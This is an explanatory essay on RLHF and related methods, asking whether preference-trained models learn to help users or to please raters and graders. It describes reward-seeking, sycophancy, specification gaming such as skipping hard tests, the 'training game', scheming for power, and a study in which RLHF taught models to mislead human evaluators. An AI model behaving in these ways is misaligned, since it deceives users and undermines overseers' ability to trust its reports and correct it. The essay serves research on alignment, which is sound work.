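# Whether preference-trained language models learn to serve users or to please raters

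## How preference training works and who the raters and users are

Preference training is the stage in building a language model at which the developer adjusts the model using judgments of which of its outputs is better. Developers pay people, called raters, to make many of these judgments. Users are the people who later talk to the finished model or give it work. Raters and users are mostly different people, and researchers disagree about what a model learns from raters and carries over to users. It might learn to help whoever is present, learn to satisfy whoever scores the answer, or acquire habits that do neither reliably. Much of the disagreement depends on details of the procedure, such as what the raters could see when they judged and what quantity the training increases.

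### From predicting text to earning a score

A language model starts as a predictor of text. In pretraining, the developer runs a neural network over a vast number of web pages, books and articles and adjusts it to give higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. The network learns a great deal about the world this way, but nothing in the objective favours answering a request over continuing it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls the objective "misaligned" for this reason and gives an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced more story prompts of the same sort, which is a fair guess at what follows such a line on a web page. *Direct Preference Optimization*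 (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that a model should know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but should not repeat it in half of its answers.

The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and their account became the standard description. First, contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the developer trained the model to imitate them. The model then generated four to nine answers to each of a further set of prompts, and a rater ranked the answers to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, each recording which answer the rater preferred.

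These pairs train a second network, the reward model. It is a language model whose last layer gives out a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. The Bradley–Terry formula, an old statistical model of paired contests, ties that number to the raters' choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

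Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The developer fits the reward model by making the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the winner of each pair and $y_l$ the loser. Because only the difference between scores affects these probabilities, adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of them, so no particular score means "true" or "good enough".

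The reward is therefore a forecast of a rater's choice. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic compared such forecasts with choices that the reward model had not seen and found them very accurate for helpfulness data. They concluded that people who talk to a high-scoring model will prefer it at a predictable rate, if those people "are well-represented by our crowdworker distribution". The prediction may therefore not hold for users who differ from the raters. The reward model can also make errors of its own. The researchers wrote two replies to a question about how American presidential elections work. One said only that the writer didn't know, and the other was a fluent account with the wrong number of electors. The reward model scored the fluent reply much higher. Bai and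 colleagues suspect that this happened partly because the reward model had been trained only on text written by models, so the raters may not have caused the error.

In the last step the developer trains the language model itself, now called the policy, to earn high scores. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

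The second term penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is normally the model as it stood after imitation. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In each round of InstructGPT's training, the policy wrote one answer to a customer's prompt and the reward model scored it. Proximal policy optimisation then shifted the policy slightly towards answers that had scored well. There were 256,000 such rounds, and no human judged the answers in any of them.

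The penalty exists because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained a policy against one model, and scored it with both. The two scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, so part of the further gain came from exploiting that model's errors.

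This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take over from earlier work and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) restates:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by the exponential of that answer's reward divided by $\beta$, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. An answer with zero probability under the reference model therefore still has zero probability, however high its reward.

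Combined with the Bradley–Terry formula, this solution shows how strongly training can magnify raters' preferences. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often and the reward model predicts that raters prefer the first 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The ideal policy's odds are 1.5 raised to the power $1/\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, it gives the first answer 60% of the time, matching the raters' predicted preference. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are about 58 to 1, so it gives the first answer about 98% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ at 0.02. Bai and colleagues set their equivalent at 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary. Real training runs do not reach the ideal policy, though, and the way reward grew with drift in the Anthropic experiments suggested that most of the training stayed fairly close to the starting point.

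The solution determines which answers a perfectly trained policy would give to the training prompts, but not how the network arrives at them. Networks with quite different inner workings could give those same answers.

### Other sources of the score

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches the same target by a shorter road. Rafailov and colleagues turn the exact solution around, so that the reward appears as a function of the policy:

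$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only differences between rewards. The developer can then fit the policy directly to the raters' pairs, raising the probability of winners and lowering that of losers relative to the reference model, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. This affects whom the model serves less than one might expect, because the data are still raters' choices and the policy is also the model that predicts them.

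Replacing the human rater with an AI is a larger change. In the method that Anthropic introduced in *Constitutional AI* (2022), humans still compared answers for helpfulness, but an AI judge compared them for harmlessness, using a list of written principles. On a page about its first such list, Anthropic wrote that the resulting model had received no human data on harmlessness. In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, a critique of both methods, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) quote an instruction telling the judge to pick the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person would more likely say". They object that this reduces harmlessness to a few virtues that can conflict. They also cite an estimate that ranking by AI costs a tenth as much as ranking by people, which helps explain why the practice spread.

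In outcome-graded reinforcement learning, the developer sets a task with a checkable result, such as a function that has to pass a set of unit tests or a mathematics problem with a known answer. The reward depends on whether the result passes the check, not on anyone's preference. Flattery can't influence a test suite, but a program can sometimes pass the tests without doing the job they are meant to check. Much of the recent experimental work on reward-seeking models uses graders of this type, and findings about unit tests need further argument before they can be applied to human raters.

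### Two ways of collecting comparisons

At least four parties shape a comparison or are affected by it: the person who writes the prompt, the person who rates the answers, the developer who tells the rater what to look for, and the user of the finished model. The two studies from 2022 filled these roles in nearly opposite ways.

| | Bai and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the prompts | The raters, in live conversations | Customers (26,584 of the reward model's training prompts) and raters (6,623) |
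| What the rater judged | Two replies at each turn | Four to nine answers to one prompt |
| What the developer asked for | The more helpful and honest reply or, in a separate task, the more harmful one | The answer that best meets the prompt writer's intent |
| How the developer chose raters | Spot checks of their writing | A screening test that included agreement with researchers |
| Agreement | About 63% between raters and researchers | About 73% among raters |

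In Anthropic's design, the rater was also the user during the conversation. A worker typed a request, saw two replies, picked one, and continued from there. A rater who wrote the request knows what it meant and can tell when a reply misses the point. Bai and colleagues write that they mostly let the workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

But these users were working for pay. Someone who asks for a cover letter in order to have something to rate will probably never send it, so a bad answer does not hurt them. Bai and colleagues told the workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect much fact-checking, and found that the workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. Sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy, can enter the data in the same way.

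The harmlessness half of the data complicates the idea that a model simply learns to please raters. Workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* of two replies, and the company trained the reward model to score that reply lower. The policy therefore did not learn from those pairs to give the person in the conversation what that person had chosen. Because the workers steered each conversation towards the worse reply, the data held many examples of what to avoid and few of a good response to a harmful request. Some early policies responded to any sign of displeasure by recommending therapy. Bai and colleagues attributed this to how they had collected the data and to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

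OpenAI's design has the opposite strengths. Most of the requests came from customers trying out the company's models through a web page, so they were closer to real use. But the raters, about 40 contractors, had to work out what a stranger wanted from the text alone, and half of the reward model's training prompts were 64 tokens or shorter. Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors to infer the writer's intent and to skip prompts that were too unclear, and they concede that a rater's reading of that intent could differ from what the user meant. For borderline cases in the final evaluations, OpenAI's written guidance was for raters to ask which answer they themselves would rather receive from a customer assistant.

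Neither study recorded the verdict of a person who had a real need and found out whether the answer met it. Anthropic's raters judged answers to their own requests, but the needs behind those requests were artificial. OpenAI used mostly real requests, but had people other than the requesters judge the answers. Both studies then trained the policy on prompts whose answers no rater saw. Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from their collected data and 369,000 that a language model had written.

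### Whom InstructGPT was aligned to

Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)", and they decline to call these human values. The raters produced the preference data. Of the nineteen who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, followed by American. The researchers wrote the raters' instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. Customers also influenced the model, because their prompts determined the tasks it was trained on. A customer is often a business with users of its own, and the paper gives the example of one that wants people to spend as long as possible on its platform, which those people may not want. The customers were also an unusual sample, because OpenAI admitted them from a waiting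 list that had started with its own employees.

Developers also influence the model indirectly, through the instructions they give raters. InstructGPT tended to hedge. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model learned from the raters' choices. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, the hedging came at least partly from a reasonable instruction rather than the raters' own tastes, and it gave the user a worse answer. OpenAI also told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when it collected training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really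 care about".

To check how well a model shaped by a few dozen people suits others, Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of raters they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy (± 0.4) and those of the left-out group with 69.6% accuracy (± 0.9). Guessing would give 50%, so the models kept about seven eighths of their advantage over chance when tested on new raters. The ceiling on accuracy is also low, since two raters agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

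The second check tested the policy. OpenAI hired new raters, who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test, to compare models. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters, who had chosen the largest InstructGPT over the largest GPT-3 85 ± 3% of the time.

These results count against one version of the worry, that the model had merely learned the quirks of particular raters. Anthropic found similar evidence. On about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model of Bai and colleagues agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the raters did, presumably because fitting one function to many people averages out their individual oddities. But averaging cannot remove what the raters have in common. OpenAI's new raters came from the same two staffing companies as the original raters, and they too were paid to judge answers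 to requests that were mostly other people's. The experiment tested whether the results carried over from one set of raters to another, but not whether they carried over to users. Ouyang and colleagues call the test preliminary and ask for work on broader groups of users.

### The change by 2026

Written documents and AI judges now supply much of the judgment that came from raters' intuition in 2022. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a long statement of how they should behave and why. Claude uses the document to produce training data for later models, including rankings of possible responses. Anthropic still engages crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", according to its system card for Claude Opus 5, a technical report on a model released in 2026.

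OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, grew out of the instructions for raters. When the first version appeared in 2024, RTInsights' *OpenAI’s New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning* reported that parts of it drew on documents OpenAI had already used for RLHF, and that it meant to give the Spec to researchers and data labellers as guidance. By March 2026, OpenAI was using the Spec as a target for training and evaluation, according to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

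Unlike the 2022 papers, both documents clearly distinguish the company, the businesses that build products on its models (which Anthropic calls operators and OpenAI calls developers) and the end users. Both also give guidance for cases where these parties' wishes conflict. The Model Spec also covers businesses that want to hold people's attention, and in it OpenAI commits to optimising answers for the benefit of users, not for revenue or for time on the site that does them no good.

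An AI model that replaces human raters can still reflect their preferences, even when it grades answers against a written document. In August 2025, OpenAI built a model to rank answers according to the Model Spec, so it could compare the model's rankings with those of members of the public. The company cautioned that the model had earlier been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it applied the Spec.

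A published specification makes it easier to see what a developer wanted, but it does not show whether a model has learned that or something else that earned the same scores. OpenAI lists this problem among the reasons its models fall short of the Model Spec. A model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in situations that the training did not cover.

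## What a model could learn from being rated

The standard example of a system that earns full reward in training for the wrong reason comes from CoinRun, a simple platform video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and picks up a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. In training they always placed the coin at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent mostly ignored it and carried on to the right-hand end, still dodging the enemies skilfully.

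The reward was correct, but on every training level, going right and getting the coin earned the same 10 points, so training rewarded both equally. "Go right" is itself a guess about what the agent had learned. Heading for the tall wall at the end of each level would look nearly the same, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to conclude that the agent had learned to move right. A follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), compared a similar agent with a script that made random rightward moves and never looked for the coin. The script got the coin in 55.5% of levels and the trained agent in 59.1%, a gap that may come only from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

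As in the game, the score doesn't determine what a model learns when it is trained on ratings, and there are more things it could learn. The game doesn't help predict which of them is likely, because its agent was a small network with no concept of raters or users.

### Who is H?

The natural answer is that the model should learn to do what people want. The best-known version of this idea comes from *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It says that an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition, now usually called intent alignment, concerns what the AI is trying to do, not whether it succeeds. An assistant who buys H apples, believing that H likes them, is aligned even if H prefers oranges. Christiano considered "trying" imprecise and "what H wants" even more problematic. He did not say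 who H is when one person scores the model and another uses it. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he described an aligned system as trying to do what "you" want and, a few sentences later, what "we" want.

This causes no problem when H is a single person, but in preference training H could be the rater, the user or the developer, and the choice matters. Suppose a user asks for a tax deadline, and the model knows the correct date but the rater wrongly believes it is a month later. A model trying to do what the user wants gives the correct date, while one trying to win the rater's approval gives the wrong one. But a conscientious rater also wants the user to get the correct date, so a model trying to do what the *rater* wants would give it too, and lose the comparison. Doing what a person wants is therefore different from getting that person's approval, whether that person is a rater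 or a user.

Ajeya Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021) uses an analogy in which the rater and the user are the same person. An eight-year-old has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, judging the candidates only by a work trial. Saints want to help the child, sycophants do whatever makes the child happy in the short term, and schemers want the company for their own purposes. All three can pass the trial. Because the child both judges the work and is meant to benefit from it, a "sycophant" here could be a model that pleases its raters or one that pleases its users.

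Ouyang and colleagues said explicitly that they were not claiming that raters, researchers or customers were the right source of preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and rejects the preferences of the user, the developer and humanity at large as targets, in favour of norms suited to the AI's role. On this view, a tutoring system would be aligned with the standards of good tutoring, regardless of what its student or raters enjoyed.

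### Five candidates

Separating raters from users, and approval from benefit, gives five things that a model might have learned.

- A model that serves the user's interests chooses the answer it expects to do the user most good, by the user's own aims, whether or not anyone likes it.
- A model that pleases the user chooses the answer it expects the user to approve of on reading it.
- A model that pleases the rater chooses the answer it expects a person like those who judged its training data to prefer, whoever is reading now.
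- A reward-seeking model has a belief about what assigns the score in its present situation, and chooses the answer it expects to score highest there.
- A model that runs on trained habits predicts nobody's reaction. Features of the prompt set off behaviours that reward once favoured.

Pleasing the rater and seeking reward are easy to confuse because in 2022 the reward model predicted raters' choices. They differ when the prediction is wrong, as it was for the fluent answer with the wrong number of electors. A reward-seeker that knew of this weakness would write such an answer even if it expected every human rater to spot the error. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what that grader rewards. In the paper, the grader need not resemble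 a person and can be a reward model in training, an automatic scorer in a test or a monitor watching a deployed model.

They also treat the developer as a third authority beside the user and the grader. When a developer wants its model to help users, following the developer's wishes and serving the user usually lead to the same answer, so the list does not include the developer separately. The exception is a developer or business customer whose interests conflict with the user's.

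A model need not fit just one description. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given kind of situation. They suggest that a model might follow rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat but reason about graders on coding tasks that resemble its training. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) sorts possible models by their goals, but he also thinks that a real model may have a mix of these goals.

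A model could learn each undesirable goal in a different way. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) that a policy is more likely to learn goals that consistently correlate with reward. If raters often reward answers because of false beliefs, being convincing correlates with reward better than being truthful does. A policy that reasons about its own training may learn goals directed at the feedback mechanism. Some features also correlate with reward by coincidence, as the right-hand end of the level did in CoinRun.

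### Dispositions and goals, ends and means

"The model pleases the user" can describe a disposition, meaning a regular tendency to produce answers that users like, or a goal that the model represents and uses to choose its answers. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann say that a policy plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured outcomes. Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent that generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts the outcome of each, and uses a learned reward model to choose among them.

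Other researchers attribute goals on the strength of behaviour alone. For Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), a motivation is a way of predicting what a model will do, with no claim about a matching mechanism inside it. Even "the code should have a closing bracket after an opening bracket" can count. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's behaviour:

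$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\tau$ is the record of what the agent did. The left-hand sum gives the probability of that record if the agent was pursuing some reward function $R$, averaged over possible reward functions with prior weights $\eta$. The right-hand sum does the same for fixed policies $d$ that need not pursue any goal. If the left-hand value is larger, the agent was behaving as though it had a goal. Langosco and colleagues worked out these sums for a small grid world, but nobody could do the same for every reward function a language model might be pursuing.

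A model with the goal of pleasing the user will change its answer when it learns that this user likes something else, while a model with a fixed habit of praise will keep praising. The distinction is not sharp, however. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) points out that a model pursuing a goal could store most of the reasoning as ready-made responses, much as an experienced waiter smiles without working out the effect on the tip. High reward by itself is also not evidence that a model represents a goal, since a model can earn it without any concept of reward, as Alex Turner argued in 2022.

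A represented goal may also be an end or a means. Carlsmith compares models to engineers who make widgets. Some want to make good widgets, and get good performance reviews as a result. Others want good reviews for their own sake, and still others want them because they lead to a raise and a nicer house. A model might seek reward as a means to avoid modification or gain power later, which Carlsmith calls scheming. The motive could also be kind, as in Carlsmith's example of a model that wants its designers to get raises. A model that serves the user also has some reason to care about the user's approval, since an offended user may stop reading before the useful part.

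Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both kinds of reward-seeking, which can look alike in training. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a test that could tell them apart. Developers offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. The model must believe the offer and know that accepting will make the developers try to train the behaviour away. A model that values reward as an end would accept, while one that wants reward only to keep its influence in deployment would decline.

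### Five cases

The predictions in the table follow from the definitions and are not experimental results. Each prediction assumes that the model is competent and fits only one description.

| | Serves the user | Pleases the user | Pleases the rater | Seeks reward | Runs on habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for a blunt review of a weak essay | Names the main faults | Sounds blunt, spares the user's feelings | Looks blunt and thorough to a stranger | Fits its belief about the grader | Gives its usual review |
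| User says flattery is unwelcome | Same verdict as before | Drops open praise | Visibly follows the request | Drops praise if it expects credit for that | Keeps praising |
| User wants loops, grader wants comprehensions | Loops | Loops | Loops, if raters would see the request | Comprehensions | The style training favoured |
| Model is sure nobody will score the answer | No change | No change | No change, if the rater is imaginary | Unclear | No change |
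| A high score is possible without doing the task | Does the task or admits failure | Whatever looks finished to the user | Whatever looks finished to a rater | Takes the shortcut | Takes it only if practised |

The weak essay shows why flattery is poor evidence about whom a model is pleasing. A model trying to please the user has to guess whether the writer wants blunt criticism or wants to hear that the essay has survived it. If it guesses the latter, it may adopt a brisk tone but object mainly to punctuation. The rater is often a stranger with no pride invested in the essay, who can easily check that a review sounds blunt but may not have time to check that its criticisms are right. Pleasing the rater could therefore produce the harsher review. A flattering model could even be trying to serve the user, on Christiano's definition, because it might honestly believe that this writer needs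 encouragement.

A user who says that flattery is unwelcome gives the model less excuse to praise a weak essay. If the praise continues unchanged, habit is the simplest explanation, though a model that tries to please users might also suspect that the user doesn't mean it. If the praise stops, nearly all the other explanations remain possible. In a better version of the test, the user makes the same remark when submitting a good essay. A model that serves the user will still call the essay good, but one that is trying to please has a reason to invent faults.

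In the coding case, the user wants explicit for-loops and the grader rewards list comprehensions, a more compact way of building a list in Python. Højmark and colleagues chose this feature because neither style is more correct than the other, so a model gives up no quality by using either. The case distinguishes reward-seeking from serving or pleasing the user, but it cannot distinguish serving from pleasing, since writing loops does both. The conflict also has to be explicit, because a model told only that graders like comprehensions might infer that users like them too and write them for the user's sake. The researchers therefore changed models' beliefs about users and graders at once.

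A shorter account of the same work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a simpler conflict. A user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4. The definition of reward-seeking predicts this behavior, but the example is a single transcript that the researchers picked out. It also does not show what human ratings teach, since the model was a version of OpenAI's o3 that had gone through reinforcement learning for capabilities and no safety training.

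The definition of reward-seeking does not determine how a model will behave when it is sure that nobody will score its answer. *Fitness-Seekers* calls a reward-seeker's behaviour in this case ambiguous. The model might act as though it were still in training, because only then would its choice affect any reward. Carlsmith distinguishes between caring about the reward the model will actually get, the reward it would get if someone selected the episode for scoring, and what some hypothetical evaluators would think. A model that cares about hypothetical evaluators need not change its behaviour at all. So a change in behaviour is evidence that the model was attending to a grader, but the absence of change proves little. It is also hard to make a model sure that nobody will score it, and experiments on habits have to work around that.

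The last case is specification gaming, where a model scores well in a way the designers did not intend. Suppose a program must pass a set of tests, and the model can mark the hard ones to be skipped. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model could learn to skip difficult tests as a narrow habit, without any wider drive to score well. A reward-seeker, meanwhile, may not cheat at all when it expects the grader to catch it. A shortcut that is new to the model reveals more, because no habit fits it exactly. Even then, a model that takes the shortcut need not be a reward-seeker. A user who sees only the message "all tests passed" will be pleased, so a model that aimed only to please that user would have the same reason to cheat.

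### Why good behaviour does not settle it

Most requests, unlike these, would get the same output from all five candidates. If someone asks what 350 degrees Fahrenheit is in Celsius, the answer, about 177, helps and pleases the user, would win a rater's vote and would pass an automatic check, and a model may also produce it from long practice. The outputs match whenever the rater and user want the same thing and the grader scores it correctly. A thousand more such answers would show that the model is competent, but not which of the five it had learned.

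Training faces the same limit. It adjusts the network according to the scores of its outputs, and identical outputs get the same score whatever produced them. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that reward-seekers, schemers and well-tuned bundles of narrower motives could all reach the maximum reward. They add that real training stops well short of the maximum, so the outcome also depends on what the model learned in pretraining and which motives are simpler for a network to encode.

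CoinRun had a simple remedy, which was to move the coin during training so that running to the end of a level no longer always earned the points. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere in the level.

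More varied training can break a habit in the same way, by creating situations in which the habit scores badly. Højmark and colleagues argue that it may fail against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly anticipates the grader in each new setting keeps scoring well. The CoinRun remedy also worked because the reward stayed attached to the coin wherever the coin went. In preference training, the reward depends on the rater's judgment, so when a rater mistakes a wrong tax deadline for the right one, the answer that pleases the rater scores higher than the one that serves the user.

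## The argument that training selects for pleasing the rater

The wrong tax deadline is one instance of a general argument that preference training will produce models that please raters rather than serve users. The argument has four premises:

1. Raters make mistakes that follow patterns.
2. A capable model can predict those mistakes.
3. Where a rater's choice and a user's interest diverge, a policy that predicts the rater scores higher than one that serves the user.
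4. Training finds whatever scores higher and keeps it.

If all four premises hold, better models make the problem worse because they predict raters more accurately. But each premise is true only under conditions that the short statement leaves out.

### The training game and the human simulator

Ajeya Cotra gave the argument its best-known form in a 2022 essay about an imaginary company called Magma. Magma uses human ratings and automatic scores to train a model, Alex, until it can do scientific research. Cotra assumes that Magma rushes development and takes only the obvious safety measures, such as penalising bad behaviour that its staff notice. By the end of training, Alex would know that it was a machine-learning model and would understand the people scoring it at least as well as a literature student understands a professor whose politics affect the marks. Sometimes a white lie, or extra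 effort on whatever is easiest to measure, would score better than an honest answer. Cotra concludes that training would push Alex towards "playing the training game", which means making its behaviour look as good as possible to Magma's researchers while knowingly disregarding their intentions whenever that would improve its score.

The training game scores higher than honesty if training includes even a few situations in which Alex can tell that dishonesty would be rewarded. If there are no such situations, the two strategies tie. The essay goes on to argue that a model that plays the training game might eventually seize power, but that conclusion requires further premises about the model's goals.

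A year earlier, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) had described a similar problem in a model that answers questions. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera would show after each of many sequences of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. The AI must have represented the tampering somewhere, since it predicted the video correctly. So the developers add a second output, called the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on scenes simple enough for people to label.

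Two quite different reporters could do well on those scenes. The "direct translator" converts what the AI knows about the vault into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions alone, and reports that. When the labels are right, both give the same answers. When a person mislabels a scene, the simulator reproduces the mistake, and training penalizes the translator for being correct. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious reason why training would find the translator, even with perfect labels.

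"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" looks for any plausible case in which a training method fails, so it presents the human simulator as a possibility, not a forecast. Its reporter also learns from labelled answers rather than comparisons. In RLHF, though, the reward model is a human simulator by design, because the developer trains it to predict what a rater would choose. It is less clear whether the policy also becomes one.

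### A thousand comparisons

Suppose a rater judges 1,000 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair is better for the user, and the rater picks it 950 times. A policy that always gives the better answer wins 950 comparisons, and one that always gives the answer the rater picks wins all 1,000.

The rater-predictor gains the extra 50 wins only if something in the question or the answers makes the rater's mistakes predictable. If the mistakes were random, caused by tiredness or a misplaced click, nobody could know in advance which 50 comparisons would go wrong. The better answer would have a 95% chance of winning each comparison, so the rater-predictor would always choose it and would also win 950 on average.

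Even a pattern in the rater's mistakes may not help the predictor. Suppose 60 of the pairs set a correct answer against a wrong one with an impressive list of references. The rater prefers the wrong answer in 25 of these pairs and makes another 25 mistakes scattered across the remaining 940. The rater is then wrong 42% of the time when there are impressive references and less than 3% of the time otherwise, which is a strong pattern. But the rater still prefers the correct answer in most of the 60 pairs, so the correct answer remains the best guess for each one, and the predictor gains nothing from knowing the pattern.

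Now suppose the references mislead the rater in 40 of the 60 pairs, and the rater makes only ten mistakes elsewhere. The predictor should choose the wrong answer in all 60. It then wins 40 of them and the user-serving policy wins 20, so the totals are 970 wins for the predictor and 950 for the user-serving policy. With a fixed pair of answers, raters' mistakes therefore reward prediction only on kinds of question where the rater is wrong more often than right.

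Training can exaggerate the difference in both directions. A rater who falls for the references in 40 cases out of 60 prefers the wrong answer by 2 to 1. If the reference model gives both answers equally often and the penalty $\beta$ is 0.1, the ideal RLHF policy gives the wrong answer $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times as often as the right one. It would get nearly all 60 wrong, although the rater got 20 of them right. On the other 940 pairs the same effect helps the user, because the policy gives the correct answer even where the rater made a mistake.

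Real policies write their own answers, however, so the number of mistakes isn't fixed. A policy might produce a persuasive kind of error that raters had rarely seen when they made their comparisons. It can also get the extra wins without modelling the rater, by learning to add references.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compared the effects of random and predictable labeling errors in a small experiment at OpenAI. They trained simple classifiers, the students, on the numerical features that a language model computes for science questions, using labels that contained errors. In one condition, the errors came from another classifier that used only some of the same features, so a student could reproduce them exactly. In the other, the researchers flipped correct labels at random until the error rate was the same. Students became much more accurate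 than their labels when the errors were random, but improved little on them when they could reproduce the errors.

### Whether fooling raters pays

An error rate of five in a hundred is optimistic for hard tasks. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people misjudged a model's work and whether RLHF made them do so more often.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues recruited 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, who had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the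 model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct judgments.

The question-answering models were trained against reward models fitted to human judgments. One was fitted to people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and the other to data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. There was too little human data to fit a reward model for programming. Wen and colleagues noticed in a pilot that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. The programming result therefore comes from an automatic grader that imitates a hurried person's testing, not from human preferences.

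| | Questions, task-specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programming, two easy tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval after RLHF | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judgments that were wrong, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

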